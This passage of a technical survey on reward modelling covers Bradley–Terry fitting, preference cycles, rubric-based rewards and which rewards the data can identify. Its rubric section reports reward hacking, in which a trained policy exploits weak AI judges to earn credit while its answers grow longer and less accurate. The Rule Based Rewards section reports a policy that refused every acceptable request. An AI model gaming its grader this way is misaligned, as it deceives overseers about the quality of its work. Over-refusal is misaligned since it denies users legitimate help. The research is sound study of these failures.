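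The same thing happens in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces each reward with β · log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)], the same ratio as in KTO. If people always choose A over B, the loss keeps falling as the policy's probability of B goes to zero, whatever the value of β. Sun and colleagues cite Azar and colleagues, who had warned of this overfitting earlier.

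In an experiment by Liu, Pan and colleagues, a reward model based on Gemma, a small Google model, learned from two-way choices without ties. It ranked 93.6 percent of test pairs correctly, but the gaps between its scores were far too large. Its average loss, measured against the larger model's probabilities, was 6.48, while a model that always predicts 50 percent has a loss of 0.69. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, the loss fell to 0.60 and accuracy rose to 94.7 percent.

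Ties help because training on them pulls the two rewards together. Soft labels also help because the loss for each pair is lowest at a finite gap between the rewards, which is 2.9 for a label of 0.95. Developers have other ways to limit the inflation. The Llama 2 team made only one pass through the data because longer training could lead to overfitting. Christiano and colleagues held back part of their data and adjusted a penalty on large network weights so that the loss on the held-back part was 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss.

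Most reward models are also trained on too few labels per pair to measure a frequency such as 73 percent. Sun and colleagues contrast them with a public ranking of 130 chatbots based on 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per chatbot. In reward modelling, each output typically appears in a single comparison, so N outputs yield only N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate reward for each output would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

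The model has to make up for this by treating similar pairs as repetitions of the same comparison. Suppose 100 different prompts each have a short right answer and a long right answer, and a different person compares each pair. If 73 people choose the short answer, a network that recognises what the pairs have in common can learn a gap of 1 in favour of concision. If the network memorises each prompt instead, it will treat each single label as perfect agreement and push every gap towards infinity. Sun and colleagues prove that a suitable network's predicted gaps approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided that the true reward varies smoothly with the network's features and that few pairs have very large gaps.

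### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues question whether developers need Bradley–Terry. If the reward model only has to pick the best of several outputs, any function that ranks them correctly is enough. They therefore split each comparison into two examples, label the preferred output 1 and the other 0, and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from one output at a time. They use the predicted log-odds as the reward.

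This classifier learns how often an output wins against its typical opponents. If each of the Mars answers meets the other three equally often, A wins 89 percent of the time, B 70, C 30 and D 11. The log-odds are about 2.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −2.1, so the order is right, but the gaps are 1.2, 1.7 and 1.2 instead of 1, 2 and 1. The order can also be wrong if some answers face stronger opponents than others. If nine in ten of B's comparisons are with A and nine in ten of C's are with D, C wins 67 percent of the time and B 33 percent. Bradley–Terry would still rank B above C, because it takes the opponent into account.

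Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in over 12,000 runs, with six language models and two datasets of requests to chatbots. An existing reward model replaced the annotators, with an adjustable error rate. Each reward model trained on these labels then picked the best of 500 outputs. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less when labels were noisy, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10 percent of labels were wrong. Picking the best of 500 depends only on the order of the rewards, so these results do not show that a classifier's rewards would work as well in fine-tuning with a KL penalty, where the spacing between rewards also matters.

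Neither a classifier nor Bradley–Terry requires both answers in a pair to respond to the same prompt, so Sun and colleagues also compared answers to different prompts. Such answers tend to differ more in quality, so annotators should mislabel fewer pairs. Comparisons across prompts produced better reward models than comparisons within prompts, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality. When the researchers paired the best and worst of ten answers to each prompt, comparing across prompts offered little advantage. The simulated annotator can easily compare across prompts because it scores every answer on one scale, but a person may find it hard to say whether a good answer about Mars is better than a good poem.

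### Preferences that no single reward can represent

A group's preferences can be inconsistent even when each person's are consistent. Suppose three people rank replies X, Y and Z from best to worst, one as X, Y, Z, another as Y, Z, X and the third as Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. This is called a Condorcet cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same cycle to show why no reward function fits these preferences. A choice share of two thirds implies a reward gap of 0.69, so the three gaps around the cycle add up to 2.08, but for any reward function they must add up to zero. The best compromise gives all three replies the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair.

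Dong and colleagues divide the reward model's excess loss, its loss above the lowest possible level, into two parts. One part comes from features too coarse to tell different replies apart, and the other from cycles that a single reward can't fit. Finer features reduce the first part but reveal more cycles. In tests on synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot replies, the excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A model with finer features can always match the coarser model's loss by ignoring the extra detail, so any increase must come from the fitting, for example from too little data.

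A model can represent cycles if it has more than one number per output. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add a term to the difference in rewards:

s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + v_Aᵀ W v_B

The chance of choosing A is σ(s). Each v is a list of numbers describing an output, and the matrix W makes the added term change sign when A and B are swapped. In the simplest case, each output is a point on a circle, and the term is a constant times the sine of the angle between two points. Spacing X, Y and Z evenly around the circle, with a constant of 0.8, gives each its two-thirds chance of beating the next. The ordinary rewards can then represent any output that beats all three, which an earlier model with only the cyclic term could not always do. On a benchmark for reward models, the combined model improved on both Bradley–Terry and the purely cyclic model, by 1.23 percent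 in the example that Huang and colleagues highlight. The gain is small, but a benchmark that tests whether models can pick out good answers may contain few cycles.

When preferences are cyclic, fine-tuning also needs a new goal, because there is no single reward to maximise. Suppose the starting model gives reply X 80 percent of the time and Y and Z 10 percent each. Fine-tuning with equal rewards for all three replies would leave the model unchanged, yet a policy that always gave Z would win about 62 percent of comparisons against it. Huang and colleagues train towards a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For this cycle, the equilibrium policy gives each reply a third of the time.

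In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) instead replace the output repeatedly. The probability of moving from the current output a to the next output b is proportional to ρ(b|x) · exp[U(a, b)], where U(a, b) is larger when people are more likely to prefer b to a. If U(a, b) is simply r(b) − r(a), the current output's reward cancels out, and one step produces the same policy as fine-tuning with a KL penalty at β = 1. Koriyama and Liang prove that when U is close to such a difference, one step nearly matches standard fine-tuning with each output's average preference as its reward, and a second step adds most of the correction for preference cycles.

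## Adding up utilities for separate features

Scores and comparisons are judgements of whole outputs. An overseer can instead judge an output's features one by one, and a program can add up what they are worth. This gives an additive reward:

r(x, y) = w₁ · f₁(x, y) + w₂ · f₂(x, y) + … + w_d · f_d(x, y)

Each f measures how strongly the output has one of d features. For a yes-or-no feature such as correctness, f is 1 or 0. Each w is a weight, and w · f is the feature's utility, the amount it contributes to the reward. In the Mars example, correctness has a weight of 3 and concision a weight of 1. Being concise therefore adds the same amount to any answer's reward, regardless of the answer's other features.

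### Where the weights come from

The overseer can state the weights directly. For the Mars prompt, this takes two statements, plus eight checks to determine which of the four answers are correct and which are concise. A new prompt requires new checks but no new statements, as long as the overseer's values stay the same.

People may find it hard to say how much each attribute is worth. They can instead rate the answers on each attribute and give some of them an overall score, and a program can work out the weights. Suppose the overseer gives A, B and C overall scores of 5, 4 and 2. A and B differ only in concision, so concision is worth 1. A and C differ only in correctness, so correctness is worth 3. The formula then predicts that D, which the overseer did not score, would get a 1.

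Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, solve a similar puzzle for an imaginary child called Alice. Her score for a story depends on its rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Alice scores four stories −3, 1, 0 and 4, and the only weights that fit are −2, 2, 1 and −1, in that order, so she likes non-linear, scary stories and dislikes rule-breaking and moral lessons. Four scores are enough to determine the weights because the stories combine the features in four independent ways and the scores contain no errors.

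A program can also infer the weights from noisy comparisons of whole outputs. Suppose 73 of 100 people choose A over B, and 88 of another 100 choose B over C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the utility gaps are about 1 and 2, so concision is worth about 1 and correctness about 3. With samples of this size, the typical error is about 0.2 for concision and 0.4 for correctness.

| Source of the weights | Judgements needed for the weights | Feature checks |
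|---|---|---|
| Overseer states them | 2 statements | 8 |
| Program fits them to overall scores | 3 scores without errors | 8 |
| Program infers them from comparisons | 200 comparisons for a rough estimate | 8 |

The number of comparisons needed to reach a given accuracy normally grows in proportion to the number of features, d, as Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) explain in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*. They prove that if only k of the features matter, the number grows with k · log(d/k) instead. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, that factor falls from 1,000 to about 46. The method that achieves this has to try every possible set of ten features, which is infeasible, but penalizing the total size of the weights comes close when the data meet certain conditions.

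### ArmoRM and attribute ratings

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, used both ratings and comparisons to build ArmoRM, an early additive reward model for chatbots. They started from an existing reward model, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and trained on comparisons. They left its network unchanged and added 19 outputs, each predicting the rating for one attribute, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity. They fitted these outputs to ratings from eight datasets by minimizing squared error.

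A second, much smaller network takes the prompt and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The weights can therefore change with the prompt, so that safety counts for a lot when a user asks about something dangerous and for little when the user wants help with algebra. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained this network on ten datasets of comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher reward. The model ArmoRM started from scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. ArmoRM's largest gains over its starting model were in reasoning, from 86.4 to 97.3, and in difficult chat, from 65.1 to 76.8, while its score on ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. These figures don't isolate the effect of separate attributes, because ArmoRM also learned from more data than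 its starting model.

### Rules that an AI judge checks

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that OpenAI developed for safety training. The features are simple propositions about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The total reward is the weighted sum of these probabilities plus the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness.

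To fit the weights, the developers needed responses in a known order. They wrote rules for what makes a good response, for example that a brief, polite refusal is better than a preachy one, and that both are better than giving out the forbidden content. A language model then wrote four responses of different quality for each of about 6,700 prompts. For each pair of responses, the loss is:

loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

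The loss reaches zero once the better response's total reward, R, is 1 higher than the other's, so it doesn't keep widening the gap as the Bradley–Terry loss does when everyone agrees. There are only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category are enough. People labelled only 518 responses, and the developers used those labels to improve the judge's instructions.

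Human evaluators then checked how often the trained policies avoided disallowed content and how often they answered acceptable requests. The rule-based policy did each 97 percent of the time. A policy trained on human safety judgements always avoided disallowed content but answered only 85 percent of acceptable requests. A policy without safety training avoided disallowed content 94 percent of the time and answered 98 percent of acceptable requests. The human judgements included too few cases in which annotators marked down a needless refusal, and the first version of the policy trained on them refused every acceptable request until the developers repaired the data. With written rules, the developers could generate the missing cases directly. The method needs a capable model as judge, because the largest model assessed the propositions with 94 percent accuracy and the smallest with 44 percent.

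### Rubrics for each prompt

Rules for refusals apply to many prompts, but a good answer about drug doses must meet mostly different criteria from a good answer about solvents. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, guided by a reference answer. The model labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and these labels have weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The reward is the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

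They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these rewards with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that draws several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. In a second version, the judge combined the criteria itself by reading the whole rubric and giving one score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, it scored up to 31 percent higher than a policy trained on scores the judge gave without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it scored 7 percent higher.

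The exact weights seem to matter less than the choice of criteria. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, the HealthBench score was 37.2 percent with importance labels and 38.8 percent without them. It fell to 34.9 percent when they kept only the essential criteria. Using one list of criteria for all prompts also did worse than using a separate rubric for each prompt.

Later systems adjust the rubric or its weights during training. A criterion that every answer meets doesn't help rank them, so *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the model that writes the rubrics alongside the policy. Yazdani and colleagues treat criteria like exam questions, which differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong candidates from weak ones. Their program finds the overall quality that best explains which criteria an answer passes and fails, and uses it as the reward. Two answers with the same number of points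 can therefore get different rewards. In one training run per method, the resulting policy met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained on added points. When the judge checked only the most informative half of the criteria, the result stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary training with every criterion checked.

The exam approach assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. That may be true for a chemistry answer, but it fits the Mars overseer less well, because correctness and concision are separate qualities, and a correct answer isn't necessarily more likely to be concise.

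### When one feature depends on another

Suppose concision is worthless in a wrong answer. The true rewards of the Mars answers are then 4, 3, 0 and 0, and no additive reward can match them. The closest fit by squared error values correctness at 3.5 and concision at 0.5:

| Answer | True reward | Closest additive reward | Reward with an interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (short, right) | 4 | 3.75 | 4 |
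| B (long, right) | 3 | 3.25 | 3 |
| C (short, wrong) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| D (long, wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

The errors are small here, but they grow with the number of minor features. Suppose correctness is worth 3, and concision, politeness, neat formatting and a citation are each worth 1. A wrong answer with all four extras gets 4 points and a right answer with none gets 3. If a policy starts with equal probabilities for these two answers and trains at β = 1, it will give the wrong one 73 percent of the time. If the extras were worth nothing in a wrong answer, the best policy would give it 5 percent of the time.

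Real rubrics can score a wrong answer above a right one too. In one example from Gunjal and colleagues, the question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, an optional one and a pitfall, with weights totaling 5.3. An answer that names the wrong solvent, and so also fails to justify the difference, can still meet the other five criteria and score 3.6 out of 5.3, or 0.68. A short answer that names the right solvent, explains why and avoids the pitfall scores only 0.55.

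An interaction term repairs this. It is an extra feature that equals the product of two others:

r = 3 · correct + 1 · (correct × concise)

This is the same as multiplying the whole sum by a gate that is zero for a wrong answer: correct × (3 + concise). *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models to answer questions about images, uses such a gate. If the judge confirms that an answer has fallen into a listed pitfall, the answer loses all credit for its conclusion and for the positive criteria. Mu and colleagues also use a product to estimate whether a response is "ideal". Their program multiplies the probabilities of all the relevant propositions, so one clear failure brings the result close to zero.

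ArmoRM's changing weights don't solve the problem, because they depend only on the prompt. The model can give concision more weight for a factual question than for a poem, but it gives concision the same weight in right and wrong answers to the same question.

Interaction terms take far more judgements to estimate than separate feature weights, since 20 features form 190 pairs. Gates magnify the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly marks answer A as incorrect, A keeps 1 of its 4 points under the additive reward but loses all of them under the gate. And if every answer to a hard prompt fails the gate, they all get the same reward and GRPO has no reward differences to learn from, whereas partial credit could still steer the policy towards better attempts.

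### Counting one thing several times

A rubric can list the same quality under several names. If the Mars rubric awards a point each for being brief, staying on topic and avoiding background, concision is in effect worth 3 points, and the short wrong answer C ties with the long right answer B. A fourth such criterion puts C ahead. This is mainly a danger when someone sets the weights by hand. A program that fits weights to overall scores would split the one point concision deserves among the duplicates. The totals would stay right, although the individual weights would mean little.

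Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's attribute ratings rose with verbosity. Because none of the weights can be negative, adding up the ratings would have rewarded length many times over. They therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted rating no longer correlated with verbosity. Some long answers are more helpful because they contain more, and the correction removes that advantage too.

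Ratings may also move together because a rater's overall impression affects all of them, which psychologists call the halo effect. Suppose a rater marks correctness and concision from 0 to 1, and each mark lands halfway between the true value and the overall impression. The short wrong answer C sounds confident and makes an overall impression of 1, while the long right answer B rambles and makes an impression of 0. C then gets 0.5 for correctness and 1 for concision, while B gets 0.5 and 0. With weights of 3 for correctness and 1 for concision, C scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5.

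If the impressions had matched the true rewards, the totals would have been exactly right, even though the separate ratings would still have been wrong. So the halo distorts the reward when the impression comes from something the overseer doesn't value, such as a confident tone. ArmoRM's ratings fit this pattern but don't prove it, because longer answers may be better in several ways. Asking separate, specific questions should reduce the influence of a general impression. Mu and colleagues observed that language models judge a narrow question, such as whether a text contains an apology, more accurately than they rate a response against a long policy.

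### What the rubric leaves out

An additive reward gives no weight to a feature that nobody listed. Suppose the Mars rubric gives 3 points for the right number and 1 point each for naming the discoverer and the year of discovery, but doesn't mention length. A version of answer B that includes both facts gets 5 points and answer A gets 3, even though this overseer prefers A.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem in a model they had trained on medical rubrics. They asked three leading language models to compare its answers with those of the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual accuracy,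 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in concision.

About 90 percent of the weight in these rubrics was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and less than 9 percent was on criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts that an answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the model went from meeting 28 percent of the inclusion criteria to meeting 43 percent, but its answers also grew longer and contained more false claims. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares this kind of reward hacking, in which the reward rises without a real improvement, to overfitting a brittle rubric.

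Rubrics don't have to make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) describes an experiment with 402 prompts containing detailed instructions. Experts had written about seven criteria for each prompt, and four fifths of the prompts were used for training. On the rest, the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while the answers became a third shorter. Scores improved most on the criteria for style, phrasing and format, and the answers still failed some of the factual ones, so the policy still seems to have learned the easier points first.

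### Mistakes about which features an output has

So far the overseer has known whether each answer is right. Now suppose the overseer skims the long wrong answer D and believes that it ends with the right number. The overseer's scores for A, B, C and D are then 4, 3, 1 and 3. Fitting weights to these scores using the true features gives correctness a weight of 1.5 and concision a weight of −0.5, so the policy will learn to give long-winded answers.

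Lang and Forré propose interpreting each score in light of what the overseer believed. If the program is told that the overseer believed D was long and right, D's score of 3 is consistent with the other scores, and the weights come out as 3 and 1. Since the overseer was wrong about D but not about what makes an answer good, the program can then apply these weights to D's true features and give it the proper reward of 0.

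This fails if the overseer never notices a feature. In another of their examples, a human overseer scores four pieces of code and misses the security flaw in one of them. The overseer believes that none of the code has a flaw, so the scores contain no information about how bad a flaw is. A reward that favours security flaws would fit the scores perfectly. Adding a fifth piece of code with a flaw that the overseer notices provides that information, even if the overseer still misses the first flaw. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the scores determine the reward if the feature combinations that the overseer believes in can be added and subtracted to produce every combination that really occurs.

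The difficulty is knowing what the overseer believed. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal features of a large language model in place of the overseer's concepts. They prove that this can work if the features can represent those concepts and the scores still determine a single reward. They leave practical tests to future work.

AI judges misread answers too, and a policy can learn to exploit their mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they had the three leading models check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical prompts during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that meets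 only half of a two-part requirement, reading an unstated claim into the answer, or giving credit for being on topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes testing for such errors directly by removing the required evidence from an answer and checking whether the judge still gives credit.

These results cast some doubt on the earlier gains from rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train their policies and to grade them on HealthBench, so part of the improvement there may come from answers that happen to score well with this judge. The gain on multiple-choice questions is more reliable evidence because those questions have fixed answers.

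### Measuring the weights in a trained reward model

A reward model trained on comparisons has no explicit weights for features, but researchers can estimate what it rewards. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label 19 features in a public dataset of 160,800 human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then fitted an additive formula to a reward model's scores for the same texts, with a separate constant for each pair so that differences between prompts wouldn't distort the weights. They did this for a model trained on the dataset and for an earlier one that wasn't.

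Training on the dataset raised the weight on harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the weight on eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. A harmless text then scored about 2 points more than a harmful one whose other features were the same, on a scale that ran from −8.5 to 6.2. The dataset was meant to teach harmlessness, so the shift was in the intended direction, but eloquence still raised the score.

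The trained model also disagreed with the human choice in 26 percent of pairs, compared with 43 percent for the earlier model. Noisy choices would produce some disagreement even with a perfect reward model. If every pair had a true reward gap of 1, people would choose the option with the lower true reward 27 percent of the time. Revel and colleagues found signs of such noise. In the pairs where both reward models disagreed with the human choice, GPT-4 Turbo's labels supported that choice only 34 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent where both models agreed with it. Agreement with the human choices also depended on style, falling by 3 points when another language model reworded some of the texts without changing their meaning. Changes in how positive the texts sounded explained part of the drop.

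Because SEAL fits an additive formula, it can miss interactions. If a reward model adds 1 for concision in right answers and 0 in wrong ones, SEAL would estimate the effect of concision as 0.5 for the four Mars answers, which is incorrect for both the right and the wrong ones. *reward-lens* (2026) instead measures how far through the network's layers the difference between two answers' rewards reaches half its final size. In a reward model with a single output, this happened about 90 percent of the way through for every kind of quality tested. In ArmoRM it happened earlier on average and varied much more from pair to pair. ArmoRM's separate attributes may explain this, but the two models also differ in their training data.

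## What scores and comparisons can determine about the true reward

More judgements reduce random error, but they may never be enough to determine the true reward. If an overseer would give the same answers under two different rewards, no number of those answers can determine which reward is right. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would leave only one possible value.

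A learned reward can be useful even if the data doesn't uniquely determine the true reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares the rewards that would produce the same data with the rewards that would produce the same trained policy. If every reward that fits the data leads to the right policy, a developer can use any of them.

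### Scores and the raters' scales

Scores on a known common scale leave the least uncertainty about the true reward. Suppose every rater gives the true reward plus 1, with random errors that average out to zero. If the average score for answer A settles at 5 as scores accumulate, its true reward is 4. The same subtraction works for every other output with enough scores, including answers to other prompts.

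Suppose each rater has a personal offset a and unit b, and gives an output with true reward r the score a + b · r. If a rater scores the Mars answers 9, 7, 3 and 1, the true rewards could be 4, 3, 1 and 0 (with an offset of 1 and a unit of 2) or 9, 7, 3 and 1 (with an offset of 0 and a unit of 1). In both cases, the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B, because the ratio of two gaps doesn't depend on the offset or the unit.

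Shared outputs can link two raters' scales, as with the harsh and lenient raters, but when the units differ too, both raters must score two outputs with different rewards. If a colleague of this rater gives A a 5 and D a 1, the rater's scores must equal twice the colleague's scores minus 1. The rater's 7 for B and 3 for C then correspond to 4 and 2 on the colleague's scale. Linking everyone's scales this way still leaves one offset and one unit unknown for the whole group. It also assumes that each rater spaces the marks evenly. If raters space them unevenly in unknown ways, their scores determine only an order.

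### Comparisons without errors

Error-free comparisons also reveal only the order of the rewards. If a set of numbers fits that order, applying any increasing function to them gives another set that fits it, as Bouyssou and Pirlot explain in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to decisions with multiple criteria. The rewards of the Mars answers could be 4, 3, 1 and 0, or 3, 2, 1 and 0, or 100, 3, 2.9 and 0.

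When people compare only answers to the same prompt, the increasing function can differ between prompts. The data then don't show whether the best answer about Mars is better than the worst answer to a request for a poem.

### What errors add

Noisy comparisons can provide more information about the true reward than error-free ones, because under the Bradley–Terry model the frequency of mistakes depends on the size of the gap in reward. With unlimited data, we could calculate the exact gap for every pair.

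One constant per prompt remains free. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, treat two rewards r and r′ as equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt:

r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x)

If we add 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt about Mars and subtract 7 from the reward of every answer to another prompt, the choice probabilities within each prompt stay the same.

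Developers can remove the constant with a convention. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) uses the common rule that the rewards must add up to zero. Under this rule, the Mars rewards become 2, 1, −1 and −2. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) covers a wider family of rules, in which a weighted sum of the rewards must be zero. The weights can be any numbers whose sum isn't zero, so setting D's reward to 0 is allowed. Requiring A and B to have equal rewards isn't allowed, because it would change the real gap between them and leave the constant undetermined.

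The unit of reward is also free if nobody knows how consistent the overseer is. Let k measure consistency:

P(A over B) = σ(k · [r(A) − r(B)])

Rewards of 4, 3, 1 and 0 with a k of 1 predict the same choices as rewards of 8, 6, 2 and 0 with a k of 0.5, because the predictions depend only on k times the difference in reward. The usual loss sets k to 1, so one unit of reward is the gap at which people choose the better answer 73 percent of the time. If two overseers care equally about the answers, the one who reads more carefully will therefore appear to have stronger preferences.

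Even the inferred ratios between reward gaps depend on the assumed shape of the noise, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise carry no information about these ratios. Suppose an overseer always knows which answer is better but presses the wrong button 10 percent of the time. The better answer then wins 90 percent of comparisons whether the gap is 1 or 4, so the data show only the order of the answers.

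### Why the comparisons have to link up

Suppose people compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across these pairs. In both pairs, they choose the short answer 73 percent of the time. The true rewards of 4, 3, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D fit these choices, but so do 4, 3, 101 and 100, which put both wrong answers far ahead of both right ones. Also comparing B with C would determine the differences between all four rewards.

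Comparisons form a graph in which each output is a point and a line joins any two outputs that people have compared. According to *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021), the Bradley–Terry model is identifiable if and only if this graph is connected, meaning that a path of lines leads from any output to any other. Four outputs therefore need at least three compared pairs. If people never compare answers to different prompts, the answers to each prompt form a separate graph, so each prompt has its own free constant.

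Ford proved in 1957 that a finite sample has to meet a stricter condition. For every way of dividing the outputs into two groups, at least one output in each group must have beaten an output in the other. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains that the condition fails if, for example, A wins all its comparisons, and then no finite reward for A fits best. This problem goes away with unlimited Bradley–Terry data, because even the worst output occasionally wins.

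### Features that never differ

A reward model based on features can sometimes predict the gap in reward between outputs that no chain of comparisons connects. But Liu and colleagues point out in their statistical survey of RLHF that comparisons can identify only the parts of a reward that affect differences within a pair. In the unlinked example, the outputs in each pair differ only in concision, so even unlimited comparisons of those pairs could not determine how much correctness contributes to the reward.

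Features that always change together cause a similar problem. If people compare only A, the short right answer, with D, the long wrong one, their comparisons show only that correctness and concision are worth 4 in total. Weights of 3 and 1 fit, but so do 0 and 4, or 5 and −1. A penalty on large weights would make the program choose 2 and 2, but that choice comes from the penalty, not the overseer.

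Two answers to the same prompt share the prompt's features, such as its topic or language, so the separate contribution of these features to the reward cancels out of every comparison. An interaction between a prompt feature and an answer feature can still affect comparisons, for example if concision matters more in answers to factual questions.

### Rewards for single steps

When an overseer judges a whole episode of behaviour, the judgement may not determine the reward for each step. Skalse and colleagues describe the remaining freedom with potential shaping, a way to move reward between steps. It assigns a number Φ to every situation, then changes the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ by this amount:

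γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a robot earns 10 for leaving a maze, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 0 at the start, 5 in the corridor, 8 at the door and 0 outside:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to corridor | 0 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Corridor to door | 0 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Door to outside | 10 | 2 | 0.81 |
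| Discounted total | 8.1 | 8.1 | |

The totals match because the shaped reward adds a location's Φ when the robot arrives there and subtracts it when the robot leaves. Only Φ at the start could change the total, and here it is zero. An overseer who scores or compares whole runs would therefore give the same answers under either reward.

The reward is even less determined for a written answer. Each partial answer is a new situation with its own value of Φ, so any way of dividing the total reward among the words will fit the data.

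Skalse and colleagues prove what each kind of judgement leaves undetermined about the true reward in an environment with finitely many situations and actions. In the noisy cases, they assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known noise level. A fragment is any stretch of behaviour, and a step is unreachable if it can't occur in any run from an allowed starting point.

| Unlimited data | What remains open |
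|---|---|
| Exact scores for whole runs | Shaping with Φ = 0 at every start, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with the same Φ at every start, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards for impossible steps only |
| Error-free comparisons of whole runs | At least the same as with noisy comparisons, plus the unit |
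| Error-free comparisons of fragments of any length | At least the unit and rewards for impossible steps, and sometimes much more |
| Preferences between gambles over whole runs | Shaping with the same Φ at every start, the unit, and rewards for unreachable steps |

Exact scores and noisy comparisons of whole runs leave almost the same uncertainty about the true reward. The only difference comes from giving Φ the same nonzero value at every start state. This shifts every run's total by the same amount, which changes the scores but not the comparisons.

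Noisy comparisons of fragments determine more about the true reward than exact scores for whole runs, because an overseer can compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose reward is zero. Real comparisons are less flexible, and if all the fragments have the same length, adding the same amount to every step's reward leaves every comparison unchanged. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of restricting fragment length to future work.

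### When order reveals the size of utilities

The ranking of options can determine the size of utilities if the reward is additive and its features have enough levels. The theory behind this is additive conjoint measurement, which *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* traces to Debreu in 1960 and to Luce and Tukey in 1964.

With only two yes-or-no features, the order of the answers doesn't determine the weights. Weights of 1.1 for correctness and 1 for concision give the Mars answers rewards of 2.1, 1.1, 1 and 0, which is the same order as with weights of 3 and 1. Any two positive weights produce this order as long as correctness is worth more than concision.

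Suppose an overseer values two features, accuracy and brevity, each with many levels. A developer starts with an answer that is 50 percent accurate and 300 words long, and sets the value of shortening it to 250 words as one unit of utility.

1. The developer asks how accurate a 300-word answer must be to equal a 250-word answer that is 50 percent accurate. The overseer settles on 60 percent, so going from 50 to 60 percent is worth one unit.
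2. The developer asks how accurate a 300-word answer must be to equal a 250-word answer that is 60 percent accurate. The overseer settles on 75 percent, so going from 60 to 75 is also worth one unit.
3. The developer asks the same question starting from 75 percent, and the overseer settles on 95.

The utilities of 50, 60, 75 and 95 percent accuracy are therefore 0, 1, 2 and 3. The overseer never stated a utility, but the answers show that going from 50 to 60 percent is worth as much as going from 75 to 95. The developer can find each matching level with error-free comparisons alone, by raising the accuracy until the overseer's preference switches.

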